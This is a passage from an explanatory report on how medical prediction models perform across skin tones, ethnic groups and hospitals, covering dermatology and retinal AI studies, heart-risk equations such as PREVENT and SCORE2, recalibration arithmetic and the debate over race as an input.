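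Tan and colleagues found that accuracy in each minority group varied with the difference between the predicted and actual rates of the outcome in that group. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. It is still useful to add data that bring a group's predicted rate closer to its actual rate. Recalibrating the model afterwards did not make up for a bad choice of added data. With the worst hospital's data, accuracy for Black patients fell by 5.9 points with recalibration and 4.1 without it. The researchers had recalibrated on patients from the combined data, whose outcome rates could differ from those at the hospital that would use the model.

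## Skin and eye photographs across skin tones and ethnic groups

Pigment is part of what a model has to read in a skin photograph, whereas most of what reveals a person's race in a heart scan lies outside the heart. Eczema looks pink on light skin but grey or violet on darker skin, according to the engineer Mohamed Akrout in an article republished by Columbia Gorge News. The mix of diseases also differs. Melanoma on the palms, soles or nails makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, according to Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*. Pigment also darkens the background in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. But the small bleeds and leaks that diabetes causes there look much the same in everyone, and models for diabetic eye disease have performed better in new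 populations than skin models have.

### Measuring skin colour

Most dermatology studies group patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, which ranks how skin reacts to ultraviolet light in six steps, from always burning (type I) to almost never burning (type VI). Doctors first used the scale for mostly white populations, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that it represents darker skin poorly. Researchers who have only a photograph can't ask the patient about sunburn, so they must guess the type from the colour.

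Estimates of skin type from images are imprecise. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI tool and a dermatologist assigned the same skin type to 45.7% of 129 images and were within one type of each other on 90.7%. Studies therefore often merge the types into two or three groups, which hides differences within each group.

The Monk scale, a newer alternative, has ten tones based on how skin looks. Researchers can also calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from the colour of each pixel:

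ITA = arctan((*L* − 50)/*b*) × 180/π

Here *L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and *b* is how yellow the pixel is. With *b* at 15, a pixel with a lightness of 70 has an angle of 53°, and one with a lightness of 40 has an angle of −34°. The angle can show differences in tone too small to change a person's category, but it depends on the photograph as well as the skin. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

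### The Diverse Dermatology Images test

Until 2022, no public collection for testing skin models included biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced one, made up of 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type using notes from an in-person visit and photographs.

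The collection has 207 images of skin types V and VI, 48 of them showing cancer, and 208 images of types I and II, 49 of them showing cancer. For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, the same sex and a similar age, to make the two groups comparable. Where they found none, they accepted a similar diagnosis.

The researchers tested three models that separate cancers from benign lesions. ModelDerm was available online, and they trained the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, on existing image collections. The table shows each model's AUROC.

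| Model | Original test | New images, all skin types | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At the thresholds from their original tests, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. HAM 10000 classified almost every image as benign, so it missed nearly all the cancers in both groups.

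Skin colour can't explain the whole fall from the original tests, because the AUROC was also far lower on light skin. The new images were harder than a typical set because they showed biopsied lesions, and doctors biopsy lesions they are unsure about. HAM 10000 was also trained only on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument held against the skin, whereas the new images were ordinary photographs.

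The kinds of cancer also differed between the groups, despite the matching. Only 16 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were common types, compared with 42 of the 49 on light skin. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (AUROC 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin), but the gap remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). ModelDerm had learned from white and Asian patients, and the other two from mostly white patients, which may be why it did better than they did on dark skin, though 16 cancers are too few to establish this.

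Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs had a combined AUROC of 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin. For common diseases, their AUROC was 0.80 on light skin and 0.81 on dark skin. Many developers use dermatologists' judgements of photographs as training labels, so the labels for dark skin may contain more errors. Adding more images labelled in the same way would not correct those errors.

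Daneshjou and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap between light and dark skin. GroupDRO and two other training methods designed to even out performance across image sources did not help. Training two models further on 60% of the new images helped, raising DeepDerm's AUROC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's to 0.74 and 0.77.

The researchers averaged these results over 20 random splits, but each test set had only about ten cancers on dark skin. The training and test images also came from the same clinics, so the models may have picked up patterns specific to Stanford's cameras and mix of diseases as well as how cancer looks on dark skin. The gain could be smaller elsewhere.

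### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined the results of six studies that reported accuracy by skin tone. The AUROC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). The difference between settings was slightly larger, with an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 on smartphones. People with dark skin who use a phone app may face both disadvantages, but the review did not measure the two together.

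Phone apps diagnose skin disease poorly on both light and dark skin. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, and three skin apps on 102 of the Stanford photographs. They named the right disease in 25.0% of attempts on types I and II and 18.4% on types V and VI. With 34 images in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The apps detected about the same share of cancers in both groups, 42.7% and 41.2%.

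Studies disagree on whether general-purpose chatbots are less accurate on darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test of GPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which the model was significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on skin types III to VI. Frederickson and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 460 lesions, 92 in each of five skin-tone groups, and found no systematic decline on darker skin. When judging from a dermoscopic image whether a lesion was malignant, the model was right 63% of the time in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest.

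The researchers found no significant differences between skin-tone groups in F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, but the model was right only 56% of the time overall, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Its errors also varied with skin tone. It caught 79% and 83% of the cancers in the two darkest groups, but only 38% to 48% in the three lighter ones, and it wrongly flagged about half of the benign lesions in the two darkest groups.

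One possible reason is that the model treats dark skin itself as a sign of cancer. Akrout says his team showed GPT-4 a harmless mole, then darkened only the skin around it. The model then classified the mole as melanoma. His team also trained a network on photographs of light-skinned patients, and it became much worse at recognising the same conditions when they digitally darkened the skin in the images. These experiments are good evidence that colour alone can change a diagnosis, because nothing else in the images changed. But a darkened photograph of a light-skinned patient may not show how the disease looks on dark skin.

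Accuracy does not always fall steadily as skin gets darker. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports a model's scores for each Fitzpatrick type. The lowest was 0.46 for type II, compared with 0.53 for type I and 0.48 for type VI.

Doctors and medical students are also often less accurate on darker skin. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) found this in 11 of the 16 studies they reviewed in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*. Participants recognised a few conditions better on darker skin, such as tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's colour. In one of the studies, help from a neural network made general practitioners more accurate on all skin tones, but the gap widened because they improved more on light skin.

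### Outlining lesions

Many skin models first outline the lesion and then classify what is inside the outline, so a poor outline can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 study in which Benčević and colleagues trained U-Net networks to outline lesions. The Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. Benčević's team tried common methods for reducing the gap, but they made no significant difference.

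Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, which used three networks and two public collections of dermoscopic images. They calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) of every pixel and compared the range of values inside the lesion with the range in the surrounding skin. The patient's overall skin tone was only weakly linked to how well the networks outlined the lesion, with correlations below 0.2 on most measures. The contrast between lesion and skin had a much clearer link, and the networks made larger errors when the two were similar in colour.

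The two findings are compatible, because a brown lesion usually stands out less on brown skin, so low contrast could be why networks do worse on dark skin. Most of Paxton and colleagues' images were of skin types I and II, and they warn that this limits what they can conclude about darker skin. If contrast is the main cause, developers could improve results for dark skin partly by training on more low-contrast lesions from patients of any skin colour, but neither study tested this.

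### Synthetic images for rare groups

When a group has few images, developers can repeat them, as the King's College London team did with heart scans, or generate new ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, did the second at Google. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. They worked as follows:

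1. Train the diffusion model on real images, telling it the diagnosis and sometimes a trait such as the patient's sex. It can also learn from images that no doctor has labelled.
2. Generate new images with every value of the trait equally common, but keep each disease as common as it was in the real data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on a mixture of real and synthetic images. For skin, the best mixture was 75% synthetic.

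The skin data came from 16,530 online consultations in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions, including three cancers. To imitate a severe shortage, the researchers removed images until the training data had at most 100 from the rarer sex. On new patients from the same source, training with synthetic images raised sensitivity for the three cancers by 27.3% relative to an ordinary network. On 6,639 images from Australia, sensitivity rose by 63.5%, and the gap between men and women also narrowed.

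These results are about sex. In the same experiment for skin tone, the synthetic images matched or improved on the ordinary network's results, but the researchers could test this only on patients from the original source, because the outside collections had no skin-tone labels. The study therefore gives no evidence that synthetic images close a skin-tone gap in a new population. The Australian test was also not completely independent, because the diffusion model had learned from unlabelled Australian images. A developer using the same method would first need images from the new population, but would not have to pay doctors to label them.

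Chest X-rays were a stricter test because the diffusion model was not trained on any images from the outside collection. Synthetic images raised the average AUROC there by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The outside collection did not record race, but within the original data the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7%.

Dermatologists judged only half of a sample of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. On those, their first diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, close to the 54% for real images. But the diseases in this sample were common or high-risk, and a diffusion model has the least training data for rare diseases on dark skin, where developers most need synthetic images. Ktena and colleagues warn that the model may produce wrong images for such combinations and teach the diagnostic model to make confident mistakes. Akrout similarly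 notes that a dataset can look diverse on a spreadsheet while its images fail to show how a disease appears on real patients.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if not treated in time. Screening programmes photograph the back of each eye and refer patients with signs of serious damage. Some early neural networks built to read these photographs did worse on groups that were scarce in their training data. *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) describes retinal models that were less accurate in people with darker skin, and others, built mostly on data from white patients, that were less accurate in Asian patients.

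*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ting and colleagues, 2017) reported more encouraging results from Singapore. The team trained a network on 76,370 images, mostly from the national screening programme, whose patients are mainly Chinese, Malay and Indian. On 14,880 other patients from the programme, it had an AUROC of 0.936 for retinopathy serious enough to refer. The team also tested it on ten other groups of people with diabetes, including African American, Hispanic, Chinese and white patients, and the AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. The groups also differed in their cameras and in who graded the images, so ethnicity is only one possible reason for that range.

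Later studies followed Google's system in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, and retina specialists who read the same patients' photographs caught 85%, both with a specificity of 95%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) checked about 1% of the patients the system had screened at 45 sites in southern India between 2019 and 2023. For severe retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 96%.

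Several factors may explain why accuracy held up better than in dermatology. The Singapore network was trained on images from three ethnic groups, whereas two of the three skin models in the Stanford test were trained on images from mostly white patients. Graders in different countries use similar scales based on visible signs, such as the number and position of bleeds, so the reference standard is similar across countries. Retinal cameras also take a standard view with their own light, while skin photographs can be taken with any phone in any lighting. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

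Image-quality checks may help too, because the software can reject a photograph that is too poor to grade. But accuracy measured only on the accepted photographs overstates how well the system serves patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that the Google system rejected 21% of 1,838 images during its early use in Thai clinics. Many clinics had no darkened room for taking the photographs, and nurses had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, sometimes far away. The sensitivity and specificity in the Indian study exclude the roughly 13% of patients who had no gradable photograph. Cataracts and small pupils, both more common in old age, can blur a photograph, so older patients are probably more likely to be excluded.

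Good results for one system are also weak evidence that another will work well. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) compared seven commercial or near-commercial systems on eye photographs of 23,724 American veterans in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% on the same photographs, so differences between patients cannot explain the spread.

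Rudnicka and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They tested eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, where 39% of the patients were South Asian, 32% White and 17% Black. Every system caught more than 95% of cases at the more severe stages, and sensitivity was largely consistent across age, sex and ethnic groups. But the systems wrongly flagged between 4% and 61% of patients with no retinopathy, depending on the system, and for some systems this rate differed between patient groups by as much as 44 percentage points. A clinic could therefore choose a system that rarely misses serious disease in any group but still send many more patients without retinopathy from one group for unnecessary checks.

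## Heart-risk equations across ethnic groups and countries

Heart-risk equations are among the oldest prediction models in everyday medicine. They use routine facts, such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, to estimate a healthy person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The doctor compares this estimate with a threshold in a treatment guideline. The American guideline of March 2026 recommends a cholesterol-lowering statin when the ten-year risk is 5% or more and considers one reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

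Calibration matters more here than in a model that only ranks patients, because the threshold is a fixed percentage. If an equation estimated everyone's risk at twice its true value, a person with a true risk of 3% would score 6% and the guideline would recommend a drug. If it estimated half the true value, a person with a true risk of 8% would score 4% and might go untreated.

### Five equations

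The Framingham score was the first heart-risk equation doctors widely adopted, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. It came from a long study of one Massachusetts town and predicted only coronary heart disease, not stroke. Later equations used data from more people and handled ethnicity in different ways.

| Equation | Development cohort | How it handles ethnicity |
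|---|---|---|
| Framingham (1998 version) | Residents of Framingham, nearly all White | Not an input |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (US, 2013) | 20,338 White and 4,288 Black Americans | Separate equations for Black and White people; all others get the White one |
| QRISK3 (Britain, 2017) | 7.9 million patients of family doctors | An input, along with the deprivation of the patient's area |
| SCORE2 (Europe, 2021) | 677,684 people in 45 studies | Not an input; four versions for countries with different death rates |
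| PREVENT (US, 2023) | 3.28 million Americans, about 80% White | Not an input |

*Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* (Ching, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate risk for Asian and Hispanic people, who have to be scored with the White equation. SCORE2's developers had no data on ethnicity, so European guidelines suggest multiplying its result by factors taken from QRISK3: 1.3 for Indian and Bangladeshi people, 1.7 for Pakistani people, 0.85 for Black Caribbean people and 0.7 for Black African and Chinese people. *Cardiovascular risk assessment in South and Middle-East Asians* reports that British guidance once similarly multiplied the Framingham score by 1.4 for South Asian men.

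SCORE2 allows for differences between countries. For example, *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* estimates that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and has moderately raised blood pressure has a 4.2% risk in a low-risk country and a 13.7% risk in a very high-risk one.

PREVENT's developers left race out of the equations and added kidney function. Doctors can also enter a measure of long-term blood sugar, the amount of protein in the urine and a deprivation score for the patient's postal area. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, the developers tested the equations on 3.33 million people from 21 datasets not used to develop them. The typical calibration slope, which compares observed with predicted risk across ten risk bands, was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men, where 1 is ideal. Asian people made up less than 3% of the development cohort, so these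 figures are weak evidence of how well the equations work for them.

### Groups that a broad label hides

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of one health system in southern California for up to ten years. They divided each group's average predicted risk by its observed risk, so a ratio above 1 means that the equation predicted too many events. The outcome in this table is all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure.

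| Group | People | Basic equation | With optional inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| All Asian | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
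| Other Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 |

The figure for all Asian people combines groups whose predicted risk ranged from almost correct to 39% too high. For heart attacks and strokes alone, the outcome that guides statin treatment, the ratio of predicted to observed risk was 1.49 for Chinese people and 1.50 for Korean people. If the error were the same at every level of risk, a Chinese patient who scored exactly 5% would have a true risk of about 3.4%.

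American datasets have often combined Pacific Islanders with Asian people. Doing so here would have hidden an error in the opposite direction. The equation underestimated cardiovascular disease among Pacific Islanders, who had the highest rate after adjustment for age and sex but were too few to change a combined group's average.

The optional inputs lowered predictions for every group, which corrected the error for Chinese people and made it much worse for White people. About three-quarters of the patients had no recent result for the optional blood sugar test, and about four-fifths had no urine result, so the experiment is a weak test of how complete data would change the predictions.

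In northern California, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients. It was accurate for Hispanic patients, predicting a risk of 5.8% against an observed 5.5%. It again overestimated risk in every Asian group, most of all in Chinese patients, whose predicted risk was 1.54 times the observed risk. That ratio is probably too high, because the observed risks match the simple proportion of patients who had an event, and follow-up averaged only eight years. A full ten years would have brought more events. Au and colleagues used a method that accounts for people who leave early.

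Yan and colleagues also compared Filipino and Mexican patients, who were similar in age, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. PREVENT predicted risk accurately for the Mexican patients but overestimated it for the Filipino patients, so the two groups must differ in something the equation does not measure.

The results for South Asian people are harder to reconcile with British practice. Relative to their predicted risk, South Asian patients in Au and colleagues' study had about 22% fewer events than White patients, whereas QRISK3 raises predicted risk by 30% for Indian people compared with White people. For Chinese patients, the two sources roughly agree (35% fewer events in California and 30% fewer in Britain). The comparison is rough because the equations have different inputs and count different events. Immigrants to the two countries also differ, and Au and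 colleagues note that Indian Americans have the highest median household income of the Asian groups they cite. A multiplier estimated in Britain may therefore be wrong in the United States.

The two Californian studies included about 35,000 South Asians, but nobody has shown that their results hold outside California. *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, a review from October 2026, therefore overstates the gap when it lists PREVENT as not validated in South Asians.

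PREVENT's errors also vary between health systems. According to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025), it underestimated risk in three large systems, while its predictions were close to the actual risk in a fourth. The underestimate was larger for women in two of the systems and for men in another.

### From one country to another

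The largest international test, *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026), used 44 observational studies and 18 drug trials. It tested PREVENT on 6.4 million people and SCORE2 on 5.4 million, and both were generally accurate across regions. However, the regions were broad, and one was "Asia/other". An equation could be accurate on average in such a region and still have errors for some groups as large as those among Chinese and Korean Californians.

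Tests in single countries show larger errors. In the Netherlands, where doctors use SCORE2's version for low-risk countries, *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population* found that this version underestimated men's risk. It was particularly inaccurate for poorer people and people of Surinamese background, for whom the versions for moderate-risk and high-risk countries were much more accurate. A country's average death rate is a poor guide to the risk of a minority within it. SCORE2 also doesn't fit all European populations equally well. *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm* reports that it worked reasonably well in a Mexican cohort but needed adjustment in a Portuguese one, although the Portuguese cohort was small.

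*Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) compared QRISK3, SCORE2 and PREVENT on UK Biobank participants. All three equations overestimated risk, especially in older people, probably because people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than average. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reported that QRISK3's calibration slope on ordinary English patients' records was 1.00 for women and 1.01 for men.

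The comparison also shows why a percentage from one equation can't be used with another's threshold, because they count different events. Over ten years, 8.5% of the men had an event that QRISK3 counts, but 3.7% had one that SCORE2 counts and 4.2% had one that PREVENT counts. In *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, Sabouret, Mafrica and colleagues (2026) warn that other health systems may need to recalibrate PREVENT locally before adopting the American thresholds.

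### Correcting the intercept

Recalibration adjusts an existing equation to a new population without rebuilding it. The simplest kind changes only the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. Researchers make this change on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a risk *p*, because adding a constant to the log-odds keeps the risk between 0% and 100%.

Suppose an equation predicts an average risk of 10% in a new town, but only 6% of the people there have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The correction is

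ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.75 − (−2.20) = −0.55

A patient with a predicted risk of 7.5% has log-odds of ln(0.075/0.925) = −2.51. Adding the correction gives −3.06, or a risk of about 4.5%. If the treatment threshold were 7.5%, patients whose original score was below about 12% would no longer reach it.

The calculation treats the average person as typical, so it somewhat underestimates the shift when risks vary widely. Software finds the exact shift by fitting the intercept to the new patients while holding everything else fixed. Most heart-risk equations are survival models, which have a baseline risk instead of an intercept. Scaling that baseline using the same evidence also gives this patient a risk of about 4.5%.

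SCORE2's country versions reset the baseline risk to suit the local population. The version for Asia and the Pacific, as Ching and colleagues describe, keeps the weights from Western cohorts and sets the baseline from local death and disease rates. Such corrections can go out of date. Singapore's older version of the Framingham score, which relied on data from 1982 to 1995, predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred in a later cohort, and researchers had to recalibrate it.

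### Correcting the slope, and refitting

A new intercept moves every prediction in the same direction. It can't repair an equation that exaggerates, giving high-risk people too high a risk and low-risk people too low a one. That requires a second number, the slope:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Suppose predictions are right for people with a predicted risk of 10%, but *b* is 0.7. Someone scored at 2% then has a true risk of about 3.3%, and someone scored at 40% has a true risk of about 28%. Slopes below 1 are common when developers overfit a model, or when risk factors matter less in the new population.

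Yan and colleagues' study shows why both numbers are necessary. The slope for Indian patients was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1, yet the predicted risk was at least 23% above the observed risk. (They measured the slope on percentages instead of log-odds, but the point is the same.) The equation correctly estimated the differences in risk between Indian patients but overestimated their risk overall.

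Adjusting the intercept and slope doesn't change the order in which the equation ranks patients, so AUROC stays the same. Suppose two people both score 8%, one because he has diabetes and the other because he smokes. If diabetes is more dangerous in the new population than in the original one, their true risks differ, but any intercept and slope will still give them the same score. Only refitting the weight for diabetes can give them different scores.

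Refitting an equation needs far more data. The northern Californian study recorded 71 cardiovascular events among its 2,369 Korean patients. With so few events, their average risk can be estimated only to within about 25% in either direction, and a separate weight for each risk factor can't be estimated reliably.

In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026) tested the White version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk for Chinese and Malay people. Recalibration improved the average and the spread of predictions in every group. In a second local cohort, the recalibrated equation did better than the original but gave inaccurate estimates for Chinese men and women and Malay women. Hong (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, found that PREVENT modestly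 underestimated risk at Duke University's hospitals and that adapting it locally barely improved its calibration.

A single correction for a mixed population can also make predictions worse for some groups. Au and colleagues' cohort was 78% White, and the basic equation underestimated White people's risk. A single intercept fitted to everyone would raise all the predictions, including those for Asian people, which were already too high. To correct both groups, researchers would need a separate intercept for each, which means using ethnicity as an input.

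### The argument over race as an input

One argument for including race is that if two groups with the same recorded risk factors have cardiovascular events at different rates, an equation that gives both the same risk will be wrong for at least one of them. In the United States this matters most for Black adults, who die of cardiovascular disease more often than White adults and are less likely to receive the statins that guidelines recommend. An equation that underestimates their risk could widen the gap in treatment.

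The American Heart Association opposes using race this way. Its statement *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026) argues that race is a social construct and that using it as a predictor implies a biological difference. It calls for developers to include the factors through which racism and poverty damage health, such as high blood pressure and deprivation, and for researchers to still check each model's accuracy by race.

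Race coefficients also have practical problems. The Pooled Cohort Equations offered only Black or White as options, which fit few patients of mixed ancestry and none of Asian ancestry. A race coefficient is an average over everyone who shares a label, so a single correction for "Asian" would suit neither Korean nor Filipino Californians. The label on file is often wrong too, as the comparisons of hospital records with patients' own answers showed.

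Much of the disagreement is about whether measured causes can replace race. So far they have done so only in part. Ching and colleagues point out that a postal area doesn't capture much of a person's circumstances, including access to good care. They also describe research from Singapore in which Malay people had a higher risk of dying from a heart attack outside hospital, even after adjustment for income, education, employment and housing. The remaining difference doesn't prove a biological cause, since no study measures every social one. Singapore's risk score still includes ethnicity, which doctors read from the patient's identity card. Au and colleagues cite evidence that adding individual social circumstances to PREVENT improved its calibration in Black and White people, so better measurement might reduce the need for race.

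### What changed when PREVENT left race out

Yan and colleagues compared PREVENT with the older Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. The two ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and PREVENT was much better calibrated. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, also found PREVENT more accurate in a nationally representative sample.

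These comparisons can't isolate the effect of race, because PREVENT's developers also used newer data, a far larger cohort and kidney function. A proper test would be to fit the same equation to the same patients with and without race. There is also contrary evidence. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who were not taking statins, the group for whom doctors need the estimate. About a quarter of Yan and colleagues' patients already took statins, which prevent some events and so make an older equation look as if it overestimates risk more than it does.

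PREVENT predicts risks about 40% to 50% lower than the older equations do, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), so the 2026 guideline lowered the treatment thresholds. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect using a national health survey of 24,199 adults. Switching equations while keeping the old 7.5% threshold would have ended statin recommendations for 10.4 million people. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored them for 7.4 million, so 3.0 million fewer people were recommended statins overall.

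The guideline also says, as a weaker recommendation, that a statin is reasonable but optional for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more, and for people aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10%. When these people are included, the number of adults who take or qualify for statins rises by 20.8 million. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points.

| Group | Firm recommendation | Including the weaker one |
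|---|---|---|
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults lost the most under the firm recommendation and gained the least under the weaker one. Diao and colleagues think the likely cause is the removal of the race coefficient, which had given Black adults a higher starting risk.

Whether the change harms Black patients depends on their true risk. Part of the loss corrects an error, since the older equations overestimated Black patients' risk in northern California. But PREVENT seems to underestimate the risk of heart attacks and strokes, with a slope of 1.21 for Black patients and 1.08 for White patients, where a slope above 1 means that predictions were too low. The estimate for Black patients is based on 631 events and has a confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.33. Diao and colleagues suggest that doctors who are unsure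 about a patient could order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, which detects disease directly.

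## Estimating accuracy in a new hospital before use

Researchers could recalibrate heart-risk equations because they had years of records showing who later had a heart attack or stroke. But a hospital considering a model usually knows its patients' ages, ethnicities and illnesses, and has few confirmed outcomes to check the model against. It can still estimate the model's accuracy by combining its own records with results from testing the model elsewhere.

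### Comparing the two groups of patients

A sensible first step is a table comparing the development cohort with the hospital's own patients. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) published one in *CardioMeta* for a model that estimates whether a person already has diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. They built the model on NHANES, a national health survey of Americans, and applied it to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

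| | Survey (development cohort) | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18,742 | 42,386 |
| Median age | 48 | 64 |
| Women | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| Diabetes | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| High blood pressure | 36.9% | 55.2% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10.8% | 35.1% |
| Missing data (median) | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The hospital patients were older and much sicker than the survey participants. The model's average AUROC for the three diseases fell from 0.839 on a later round of the survey to 0.746 on the hospital patients. Further training on some of the hospital's data raised it to 0.812. This recovered about 70% of the loss, so most of the drop came from patterns that differed between the survey and the hospital.

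The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for not ill), also worsened from 0.132 to 0.184. This is weaker evidence, because the score rises when an illness becomes more common. Predicting the average risk for everyone would score roughly 0.15 in the survey and 0.23 in the hospital.

A table limited to age and sex can miss large differences between hospitals. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied Dutch patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. Across the five largest hospitals, the average age ranged only from 78.5 to 80.0, but the share of patients whose new valve was inserted through an artery in the groin ranged from 56% to 95%.

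Tables also show one trait at a time. Two hospitals can have the same average age and the same rate of diabetes even if the diabetic patients are mostly old in one and mostly young in the other. To compare all the traits together, researchers can pool the records of both groups, label each record with its source, and train a classifier to predict the label. An AUROC close to 0.5 on held-out records means the groups are hard to tell apart, while one close to 1 means they barely overlap.

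Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that researchers usually use logistic regression for this, which can miss differences in combinations of traits. A high AUROC can come from a harmless difference, such as a laboratory reporting one more decimal place.

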